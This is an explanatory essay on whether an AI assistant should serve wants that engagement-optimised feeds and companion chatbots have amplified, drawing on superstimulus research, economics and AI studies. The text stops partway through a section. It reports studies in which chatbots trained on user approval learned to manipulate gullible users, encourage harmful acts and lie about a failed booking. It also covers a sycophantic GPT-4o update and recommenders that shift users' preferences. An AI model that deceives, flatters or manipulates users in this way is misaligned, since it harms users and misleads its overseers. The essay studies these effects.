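# Which wants should an AI serve when other AI systems have amplified them?

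## What is a preference formed under an engineered superstimulus?

Companies that make video feeds, games and companion chatbots compete for people's time, and they use machine learning to find whatever draws the strongest response. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, use the term supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, for an artificial stimulus that triggers an existing response more strongly than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. An engineered superstimulus is one that somebody found or made by optimising for people's measured responses. An amplified preference is a want that exposure to an engineered superstimulus has strengthened or created. Such a preference poses a practical problem for a second AI system that had no part in amplifying it but has to work for the person who now has it.

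### Mira, in three versions

Mira, an invented user, spends four hours a night on her phone, some of it on a video feed ranked by an AI system and some on an AI companion app. These are the amplifying systems in this example. Her AI assistant, which comes from another company, manages her calendar, spending and notifications. One Sunday she asks it to clear her evenings for the coming month and renew the companion subscription. Both requests are legal, the subscription is cheap, and the assistant could do both in seconds.

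Suppose first that Mira is an unwilling user. She wishes she did not want the app, and she has told the assistant so. Her request conflicts with that wish, but both are hers and current, so the assistant can ask which one she wants it to act on, or offer a limit she might welcome.

Mira as a willing user enjoys the feed, is fond of the companion, thinks four hours is a good use of an evening, and has never said otherwise. Any reason to doubt her want would have to come from how it was formed. If an assistant overrode her word for that reason, it would be treating a competent adult as a poor judge of how to spend her own evenings.

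Suppose instead that Mira is a converted user. Last winter she said that the app was eating her life and asked for help cutting down, but she went on using it. Now she says that she was too hard on herself, and she defends the four hours as warmly as the willing user does. Unlike the willing user, she has contradicted her earlier statement, and she spent the months in between exposed to the systems suspected of amplifying her want. The amplification may have produced her new opinion, or she may have changed her mind in the ordinary way, by using the app and finding that she had misjudged it. Asking her again won't settle which, because she would answer using the same judgement that the amplification may have altered.

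A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. A stated preference is one that the person reports when asked. A reflective preference is one that she holds, or would hold, after informed and unhurried thought. Mira's revealed preference is the same in every version, so an assistant that looked only at her behaviour could not tell the versions apart. It could identify the unwilling user from her current statements, but it would need a record of her past statements to tell the willing user from the converted one.

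### The bird on the plaster egg

The idea of the superstimulus comes from the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who built dummies to find out what triggers an animal's instinctive behaviour. In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett (2010) describes his best-known result, in which songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey dapples left them for Day-Glo blue plaster eggs with black polka dots. The fake eggs were so large that the birds kept sliding off and hopping back on. In an article of the same name in *The Scientist*, she also reports that male fritillary butterflies preferred a rotating cylinder with brown stripes to a live female.

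Tinbergen (1948) explained the mechanism behind superstimuli in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*. An innate response depends on a few features of an object, which he called sign stimuli, and not on the rest. Male sticklebacks defending their territory attacked crude models with red undersides far more than realistic ones without the red. Males also courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly but responded little to a real dead fish of normal shape. The effects of these signs add up, so a model that is weak in one can compensate with another. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* concludes from this that an object combining several such signs may trigger a stronger response than any natural object, or almost any. A bird that responds to the signs of an egg, for example, has no separate way to test whether an egg is there.

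*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of shell-dwelling fish, offers one possible explanation for why evolution would leave such a gap. Under natural conditions, a preference for slightly exaggerated features can bring benefits that outweigh the harm of sometimes choosing something too exaggerated. A preference for the extreme version does little harm if animals hardly ever encounter it.

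*Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Viola Ross-Smith, 2009) lists supernormal responses to the size or colour of eggs in herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers. The details vary by species, and bright colours do not always make an egg more attractive. In the experiments Tinbergen describes, herring gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally. When a red egg had the right shape, they repeatedly started to sit on it and then pecked at it, because the shape released sitting and the colour released pecking.

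Ross-Smith also tested gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. Tinbergen and a colleague had found that chicks peck even faster at a thin red rod with three white rings. When she offered chicks seven models, the rod drew significantly more pecks than any of the other six, which did not differ significantly from one another. But in Tinbergen's original data on the colour of the spot, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He attributed this to having shown the red model more often than the others, and adjusted the figures without rerunning the experiment. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reported a rerun with equal showings, in which red drew the most pecks.

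A superstimulus need not amplify anybody's preference. When a chick attacks the rod on its first day of life, the rod reveals a response that was already strong. A preference is amplified only if exposure changes it, and the evidence for this in chicks is mixed. When ten Cate and colleagues showed the red model more often, the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. Ross-Smith found something closer to amplification. Chicks whose test series consisted mostly of rod-like models pecked at an ordinary control model about 20 times in 30 seconds, against about 10 for chicks whose series had few rod-like features. She suggests that the attractive models had raised their general level of pecking. A short-lived effect in newly hatched gulls is too little to support a theory about Mira. But these studies do show that "the feed is a superstimulus" and "the feed has made her want it more" are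 separate claims, and that the second needs its own evidence.

### Candy bars and people

Animals encounter superstimuli mostly in experiments. Barrett argues that people make their own, including candy, pornography, stuffed animals and atomic bombs. She thinks the human brain also allows people to recognise a superstimulus and stop responding to it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization*, offers an explanation of why superstimuli are so common. A candy bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food in the environment where human taste evolved. In that environment, tastiness went along with nourishment, so people could use taste to judge whether food was nourishing. Manufacturers can now make food tasty without making it nourishing. Because buyers "can't taste healthfulness", manufacturers have a stronger incentive to make food tasty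 than to make it healthy.

Yudkowsky then argues that competition gives game companies a reason to make their products addictive enough to damage players, even though players need jobs to pay their subscriptions. In his illustration, a game that is 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's players, so each company has a reason to go a little further than the last. He doubts that people can just refuse, since he thinks resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of mental energy. Psychologists have had trouble reproducing this depletion effect, but his weaker point, that refusing takes effort, doesn't depend on it.

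A reader makes a good point in a reply to the essay: people who know that candy tempts them can choose a workplace without a candy machine, and in economic models, such methods of self-control repeatedly turn out to be enough unless people underestimate their own weakness. For the unwilling Mira, an assistant that controls her calendar and her card could be one such method. The willing Mira sees no weakness to guard against, and she may or may not be underestimating one.

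The case for extending this to humans rests partly on evidence and partly on resemblance. The evidence is strongest for faces. *Creepy cats and strange high houses* cites earlier research which found that make-up has a large effect on female attractiveness and that slightly enlarging the eyes also increases it. *Beautification of images by generative adversarial networks* used image-generating neural networks to alter pictures and found an effect broadly in line with the theory, but the effect shrank when the alterations were strong, which the theory did not predict. For food, *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* reports that laboratory animals preferred intense sweetness to cocaine. It also suggests that sugary drinks work on people as superstimuli, but describes this as speculation.

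*Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, a qualitative study of people who love fictional characters, is the closest this literature comes to Mira's companion. Many of them described the characters as more attractive than real people, often citing emotional safety: "fictional characters cannot disappoint you." Because these are people's own explanations of their feelings, they only suggest what might be true of companion apps. On war and atomic bombs, Barrett offers little more than an analogy.

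Even among birds, researchers have to test for the effect case by case. Cuckoo chicks are the textbook natural example because their begging calls supposedly drive foster parents to overfeed them. But *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that when researchers played such calls to barn swallows, feeding did not increase, and the males fed their young less often. So the fact that a product is loud, bright and popular doesn't show that it is a superstimulus.

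Yudkowsky's gap between a signal and what it used to track still applies to Mira's case. Quick replies and steady attention were once fair evidence that somebody cared, but an app can supply both without anyone caring. The definition of a superstimulus should leave open whether that makes her evenings worse. LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's ideas circulate, defines superstimuli as modern inventions that are also detrimental to survival, reproduction or other high-level goals. Under that definition, calling the willing Mira's feed a superstimulus would assume it harms her before anyone had looked at her life. Barrett (2016), an encyclopedia entry also called *Supernormal Stimuli*, requires only a stronger reaction than the original stimulus draws, and that neutral sense is the better one to use.

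An engineered superstimulus has been optimised to produce a strong response. Tinbergen did this slowly, by varying his models and counting the responses. Chocolate makers have tuned their recipes for maximal effect, according to *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation*. *The age of superstimuli*, a blog post, describes social media sites that have A/B tested every detail, showing different versions to different users and keeping the one that holds them longer. An AI-ranked feed can do this testing and selection continuously.

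### Learning, persuasion and overdriven responses

Some of the wants that Mira picks up from a screen are not amplified preferences of the worrying kind. Suppose the feed shows her a slow Iranian film, she watches twenty more, and by the end she sees things in them that she could not see at the start. She has learned to like these films, and her want rests on a new ability to appreciate them. Or suppose the companion persuades her that evenings alone are better for her health than evenings out. Persuasion works through a claim, so if the claim is false, she can find that out and may drop the want.

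Faces, sudden movements and warm replies within a second act on tendencies Mira already had, but more strongly or more often than ordinary life usually does. Her response can therefore be overdriven without any new ability or belief. Explaining this to her may not weaken the pull. Barrett calls recognition the most important step, and it may well help her resist, but a person can recognise a candy bar as a superstimulus and still want it.

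Animal studies give the distinction some support. Tinbergen describes a cichlid species in which males raised in isolation would court a silvery ball, while males raised among their own kind courted only live females. Experience had made the response more discriminating. Ross-Smith found a similar pattern in gull chicks. The heavier chicks, which were probably older, pecked more at real heads and less at flat cardboard ones. But learning doesn't reliably protect against exaggerated stimuli. In an effect called peak shift, animals that have learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one often respond most strongly to an exaggerated version of the rewarded one. If people work the same way, a feed could amplify a taste that Mira acquired last year as well as one she was born with.

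In practice a single evening will contain all of these. One rough way to sort them is to imagine the app with its exaggerations turned down, so that the companion takes an hour to answer and the feed stops when a video ends. A want based on what Mira has learned should mostly survive the change, while one that collapses probably depended on the intensity. The test can mislead, since people would also lose interest in a novel if it were made duller, and that doesn't mean there was anything wrong with wanting to read the original.

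### Inheriting a want

Many worries about AI and preferences concern a system that changes its own user, such as a companion app that makes Mira lonelier and so keeps her as a customer. In such cases, the obvious place to intervene is the system itself, because its developer can stop rewarding it for the change.

Mira's assistant, by contrast, never ranked a video for her or wrote her a goodnight message, and correcting its own training won't undo the months she has spent with systems that did. Another company's optimisation has already shaped the want it is asked to serve. If it clears her evenings and pays the subscription, it uses her calendar and money to serve that optimisation. If it tries to weaken the want, it becomes a system that shapes its own user, and its maker may have commercial reasons to prefer that she spend her evenings elsewhere. Ignoring the request isn't neutral either,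 because then the subscription lapses and other people's meetings fill her evenings.

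## How do AI systems amplify what people want?

The systems that rank Mira's videos and write her companion's messages improve through a loop. A company records how people respond to what they see, then trains a model to predict those responses. It uses the predictions to pick or write the content that should score highest and shows that content to its users. Their new responses become training data for the next round. If the content has changed the users, the next model learns from their changed responses.

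*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) documents one such loop at Meta, which built 15 versions of the language model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to raise engagement. To measure engagement, Meta logged whether a user sent another message within ten minutes of a reply, and whether the user reacted with a thumbs-up or a heart. Trained annotators also chose the more engaging of two replies. Their choices became the main training signal because user reactions are noisy.

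The team trained a reward model on these choices, which gives each reply a score r. They modeled the chance that a person will prefer reply A to reply B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made.

The team then took real conversations, had a chat model write several candidate replies to each, and kept the highest-scoring reply if it cleared a threshold. They trained the next chat model on the replies they kept, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Randomly chosen users got the new version for a week while others kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement on both of the team's measures. The largest gain in how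 regularly people used the characters was 8.8%. Among people who used them at all, the largest gain in how much they used them was 19.4%.

Whether the users themselves have changed is harder to observe. People may chat more with a new version because its replies suit tastes they already had, because the replies are a stronger superstimulus, or because a week of them has amplified the want itself. A company could test for this last effect by giving both groups the same version afterwards and checking whether the people who had the more engaging one still chat more. Comparing the groups while they have different versions can't distinguish these explanations, and neither can Mira's four hours a night.

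### Selecting, generating and tailoring

A feed that ranks human-made videos can't show Mira anything stronger than the strongest video somebody has uploaded. Creators learn what the ranking favours and make more of it, but that takes them time. *I Am a Fake Loop* (Hendlin, 2018) similarly describes advertising as a process that selects for whatever captures human instincts and judges it by profit alone. Hendlin thinks that advertisers mostly don't understand what they are exploiting. The ranking in an engagement loop can likewise find a sign stimulus without anyone at the video company knowing what one is.

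A generative model can produce as many candidates as the company will pay for, rather than choosing from a fixed catalogue. But it is limited by the accuracy of the predictor, as Nie and colleagues found with the twelfth version of their chat model. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the new replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. But people used the characters barely more regularly, and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Training had pushed the chat model towards replies that the reward model overrated. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Optimising against one predictor eventually stops working, and further gains depend on new responses from people.

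Tailoring fits an AI system to one person rather than to the average user. A feed can do this with Mira's viewing history, and a companion with its memory of their conversations. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared personalised and ordinary chatbots among 992 people who asked for advice every day for five days. People with personalised models sought advice and shared information differently. What people share matters for companions because anything Mira tells one can help fit it to her more closely. But a five-day study of advice can't show that anyone's wants have changed. In politics, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that customised AI messages persuaded people much more than a single generic one.

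### A recommender that changes its users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to model how recommender systems change their users' preferences. The researchers used simulated users, because nobody can directly observe a real person's preferences to check a model against them.

Each simulated user has a preference u at time t, and an item x is worth u · x to that user, which measures how well the two match. The recommender offers a set of items, and the user picks one with a probability that rises with its value. The user's preference then shifts, following a rule from economics, towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy well. The simulation also makes users with particular tastes choose more predictably, so that a recommender can earn more engagement from them.

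One study compared a myopic recommender, which maximises engagement at the next step only, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long run. The long-run recommender drove users away from their starting preferences and concentrated their preferences in one region. The myopic one did the same, but less strongly. The table shows the engagement each recommender earned, followed by the value of the same items according to the preferences users started with and those they would have developed with a random feed.

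| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-run recommender is the best choice if only engagement matters, but the items it got users to consume had slightly negative value by the preferences those users started with. The penalised version was trained on all three standards at once. The researchers call its loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30% of the unpenalised version's engagement, and few companies would give up that much voluntarily.

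The simulation shows that a system can raise engagement by changing people even if nobody designed it to, and theorists have since proved that optimizing over long horizons can reward such influence. The simulation can't show how often real feeds do this, because Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. They also use "preference" to mean whatever drives a user's current choice, whether or not the user endorses it.

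### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by being useful or by telling people what they want to hear. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users and rate the replies. After each round, they trained the chatbot towards replies that had earned approval and away from those that hadn't. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they felt drawn to things like drugs or violence, and rated it well if it encouraged them, which it learned to do within a few rounds. In another, the chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through.

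The researchers then had only 2% of the therapy users reward encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or dependence. The chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, didn't detect this. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead.

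Most of these simulated users already wanted what the chatbot encouraged, so it was indulging a bad want without necessarily strengthening it. In one setting that came closer to creating a want, users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, and the trained chatbot left out the drawbacks and greatly raised the share who went ahead. But the researchers had designed those users to have a good experience afterwards and rate the chatbot more highly for it, a design they admit is unrealistic.

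Five months later, OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real people. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

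Users did approve of the update, but OpenAI later concluded that their approval should not have been decisive. Users had the update for only a few days, which is too short to learn whether people like flattery more as they get more of it.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat it as a reason to block a launch. Meta has since published its own experiment with user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would earn a heart, then used its predictions as a reward for training chatbots, alongside helpfulness and safety. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The chatbot optimised most strongly for hearts raised that rate by 28%, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Because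 people often leave a heart as they say goodbye, the chatbot also began saying goodbye too early, sometimes several times in a row, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions.

This makes it risky to treat engagement as one thing. A companion optimised for Mira's hearts might encourage her to go to bed early, while one optimised to get another message from her within ten minutes would keep her up. The loop strengthens whatever the company counts, along with anything correlated with it.

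Researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy comes from feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found sycophancy in models before any training on feedback, and a later test on OpenAI's models that failed to reproduce the finding. It also cites a study of 11 models, which in 48% of cases supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. That study reports that the preference data developers train on rewards this kind of validation. Friendliness may also contribute to sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. Warmth is much of what a companion app sells, so its maker has a commercial reason to accept more wrong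 answers.

### Slop and streaming figures

Cheap, plentiful AI-generated media made with little effort has become known as slop. Some critics argue that it is also hyperpalatable, a word for food engineered to be hard to stop eating. An image generator can produce kittens with bigger eyes than any real kitten, and faces more symmetrical than any real face. Each picture costs almost nothing, so people who want attention can post many variants and copy whichever does best. The critics argue that viewers get used to the exaggerated pictures and start to find ordinary ones dull, so the next picture has to exaggerate more to stand out. If the most popular pictures end up in the training data for later models, those models start from the exaggerated versions.

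The claim about easily made variants is plausible, since it describes the same loop with people doing some of the selecting. The claim that viewers' tastes keep moving towards the extreme is mostly conjecture. Artists and propagandists have always tried things out on the public and repeated what worked, and AI may only speed this up. A style can also go out of fashion because it is everywhere.

Music offers a rough check on whether supply creates demand. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, gives figures from Deezer, a French streaming service that detects fully AI-generated songs. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 of these songs a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but they account for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, probably played by bots, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026)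 explains. At that rate, people listening to AI songs would make up less than half a percent of all streams, so uploading so many has evidently not made many people want them.

The figures are weaker evidence about hyperpalatable music, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so few listeners come across them by accident. Many uploaders are after royalties, which bots can generate without anyone liking the song. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't tell AI songs from a human one, which suggests that the AI songs imitate human music competently without exaggerating it. AI songs made up about 0.5% of streams when they were 34% of uploads, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. Their share of streams has since risen, which either more listeners or more bots could explain.

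### Covert and open persuasion

A companion app has weeks or months to influence someone, but that much time may not give it great influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot and four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The rest had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

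The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on payments of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, while the open conversation shifted it by about 21 points.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economics, 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. When it did appear, it was typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But limited exposure can't be the whole explanation, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often, yet their views shifted no more. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less inclined to keep using it. A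 company may lose users if it pushes them too hard, which somewhat limits amplification.

Open persuasion works much better, and it can change what people do as well as what they think. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat world-championship debaters and raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no sign of comparable effects outside such studies.

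These results are a reason to expect less influence from a chatbot's passing remarks. They are less relevant to wants like Mira's, which needn't depend on any claim. The covert chatbot also followed one fixed instruction, and nobody retrained it on the remarks that worked, so most of the loop was missing. It raised its subject in about 3% of conversations, while Mira opens her feed and companion herself, and they influence her with every video and message.

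A smaller experiment in the same study is closer to her case. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented it favourably or weighed its pros and cons. The favourable version raised people's opinion of social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The converted Mira's opinion of her app changed in the same direction over a winter when she could have asked her companion at any time whether four hours a night was too much.

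## Does a choice show what a person prefers?

Most nights Mira could read, phone a friend or go to bed early, but she opens the feed instead. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices like this one. Companies that tune their products for engagement do the same when they treat more watching and more messages as evidence that people are getting what they want. An assistant that reasoned this way would clear Mira's evenings for the feed and renew her subscription in all three versions of her case.

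### Predicting choices and judging lives

Economists once assumed that people chose whatever they expected to give them the most pleasure. Because nobody could measure pleasure accurately, Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that economists should use only the order in which people rank their options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Paul Samuelson went further in 1938 and proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without referring to anything in the chooser's mind.

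In the simplest version of this theory, an option X is at least as good as Y for Mira if she has ever chosen X when she could have had Y. The weak axiom of revealed preference also requires her choices to be consistent. If she chooses X when Y is available, she must never choose Y and leave X when she could have either. She would break the axiom if she chose the feed over a novel on Monday and the novel over the feed on Tuesday, even if she could also have gone to a concert on Tuesday.

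Sensible people sometimes break the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visitor who would rather stay for tea than go home, but who leaves in a hurry when his friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. He has learned something about his friend from the offer, which the axiom doesn't allow for. Following the axiom doesn't prove much about what a person wants either. The unwilling Mira's choices are perfectly consistent, but she opens the feed every night and wishes she didn't.

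None of this is a problem if the goal is only to predict what Mira will do next. Some economists hold that preferences are just patterns in people's choices, and a feed can predict her next click without assessing whether the click is good for her. Concluding that she is better off when she gets what she chooses requires a further premise, which few philosophers accept for every preference. One reason is that people also choose out of concern for others, a sense of justice or loyalty to a tradition. If "preference" covers all these motives, preferences will explain choices well, but satisfying them needn't benefit the chooser.

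### Why defer to choices anyway?

An assistant may have reasons to follow Mira's choices even if they are imperfect evidence of what is good for her. How she spends her evenings is up to her, and an assistant that does what she picks respects that.

Anyone who sets aside some of a person's preferences has to decide which ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that paternalism is hard to avoid if someone other than that person decides. With an AI assistant, the assistant's maker would decide, and it has its own commercial interests.

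Deferring to people's choices also spares the assistant's designers from having to decide whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied wishes or decent material conditions, a question on which philosophers disagree. Another merit of choices is that people give something up to make them. Someone who spends four hours on a feed gives up an evening, whereas anyone can say that they mean to read more.

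These are good reasons to do what the willing Mira asks. They are less decisive for the unwilling Mira, who has told the assistant that she wants to cut down. If the assistant goes by her behaviour, it overrides what she said, and respect for her can't require that. A designer who defers to Mira because she has the right to decide needs no theory of the good, but a designer who claims that her choices show what is good for her has adopted such a theory.

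### Heavy use as a plan

The unwilling Mira looks like a counterexample to the idea that people choose what they prefer. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argue that even addiction can be rational, meaning that it can follow from a consistent plan to maximise utility over time. In their theory, a person's past consumption of a good affects how much of it they consume now, and strong addiction requires this effect to be large. As Gruber and Köszegi (2001) explain, people in the model recognise that a good is addictive and may take it up anyway, because their gain from it outweighs the harm of their future addiction.

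The theory can also explain sudden changes. When past use has a strong effect, some levels of use are unstable, so a small increase can lead to much heavier use and a small decrease can lead to abstention. Mira might stay at an hour a night until a lonely week pushes her to ninety minutes, then drift up to four hours. Quitting all at once can be the sensible way to end a strong addiction, even if it looks desperate.

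If the theory is right, governments should regulate addictive goods only because of the harm users do to other people. An assistant would likewise have no reason to interfere with Mira's four hours for her own sake.

The theory predicts that people will respond now to prices they expect later. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi showed that earlier evidence for this was very fragile, then devised a better test using monthly cigarette data and tax increases that American states had passed but not yet put into effect. Consumption fell once an increase had been announced, so smokers evidently look ahead.

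But people who look ahead may still have trouble controlling themselves. A smoker who expects to give in next month has a reason to smoke less now if cigarettes will cost more then. The philosopher Jon Elster objects that the theory fits badly with the ambivalence of many addicted people, who often want help controlling themselves. Someone following a consistent plan has little use for a lock on the cupboard, but the unwilling Mira is asking for one.

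The theory also assumes that people know what they are starting. A smoker in 1988 could at least see what cigarettes did to other smokers. When Mira installed her feed, she couldn't have known how habit-forming later versions would be, because the company hadn't trained them yet. Still, Becker and Murphy show that heavy, habit-forming use isn't by itself proof of a mistake. That gives the willing Mira some protection against an assistant that would conclude from her hours of use alone that she is making one.

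### Three objections to following behaviour

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) acknowledges practical advantages to aligning AI with revealed preferences, the preferences people show through their choices. An AI system can observe behaviour directly and respond to it in real time, and economists have studied the approach thoroughly. But Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, gives three reasons against it.

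People sometimes prefer things that harm them. They may not know about the harm, may be addicted, may heavily discount the future, or may want to hurt themselves. People also have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality, and some preferences are plainly malicious. An AI system that automatically counted these preferences could restrict other people's freedom or make them less happy. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who have had so little opportunity that they are more easily reconciled to deprivation. Such people may ask for less than they deserve, and an AI system that gave them only what they asked for would help keep them deprived.

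The objection about harm is most relevant to Mira, but it applies only if the four hours harm her, which her behaviour can't show. Preferences about other people matter less because her request is about her own evenings. Adaptation usually shrinks a want to fit what is available, whereas amplification enlarges it, but both could have affected her want. If Mira's friends have moved away, the companion may have become the best of a poor set of options and then made itself harder to leave.

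Gabriel also points out that many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal, a technical problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell call degeneracy. Mira may be watching because she wants to see good videos or because she wants to put off going to bed alone. She may also have no goal and be unable to stop. More records of the same viewing won't narrow down these explanations without an assumption about how rational she is. Gabriel considers having an AI serve the preferences a person would have if they were informed and rational, but the system would then need a standard for correcting what it observes.

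### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists have found one way that a person's pursuit of a reward can mislead an observer about how much the person enjoys it. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge came to think that dopamine produces a drive to seek rewards, which they call wanting, and that pleasure, which they call liking, depends on other mechanisms. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence.

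Researchers measured liking separately from pursuit by watching animals' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. When researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions, the rats no longer ate or drank on their own, but they still licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder but showed no greater sign of enjoying it. In a later experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala whenever rats encountered a rod that gave them mild but painful shocks. The rats kept going back to touch the rod, and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

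Similar splits occur in people. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use.

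Robinson and Berridge infer that repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people react more strongly to anything associated with the drug. The effect can last for years after they stop using it. These people come to want the drug more while liking it the same amount or less, so how much they consume is no longer a guide to how much they enjoy it.

In Robinson and Berridge's theory, excessive wanting distorts the process of choosing, but the person still chooses the drug. They can also resist at some moments and respond to rewards and punishments, so smokers who cut down before a tax rise fit this theory as well as they fit Becker and Murphy's.

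It is less clear how much of this applies to a feed. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain drug addiction, and they stress that most people who try drugs never become addicted. Even among people who try heroin, only 25–40% do. They now think that some people become sensitised without drugs, but their examples from brain imaging are binge eating, gambling and sex or pornography. One of their findings from animals is that rats are more strongly attracted to a signal that is followed by food half the time than to one that is always followed by food. This seems similar to scrolling a feed, where a person never knows whether the next video will be good. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* describes the theory as useful but incomplete, because it explains why motivation grows but covers little of the processes that normally hold it back.

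The distinction suggests that an assistant should ask Mira how much she enjoyed last night, as well as note how long she stayed. Her answer wouldn't fully settle what she prefers, because the unwilling Mira might have enjoyed every minute and still wish she had spent the evening on something else.

### One user, two selves

A platform can misread its users even if its only goal is to make them happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a model in which a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item in a feed, there is a probability p that the impulsive self wants another, in which case the user continues. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

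After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective self is still interested. While it is, an item is worth v to it on average. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have done with the time. The expected length of a session and its expected net value to the reflective self are then:

- Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
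- Net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose Mira's reflective self wants exactly one video, so q is 0. The expected length is then 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.5, she watches 2 videos on average, and if the company raises p to 0.95, the average rises to 20. To her reflective self, every video after the first is worth less than the time it takes.

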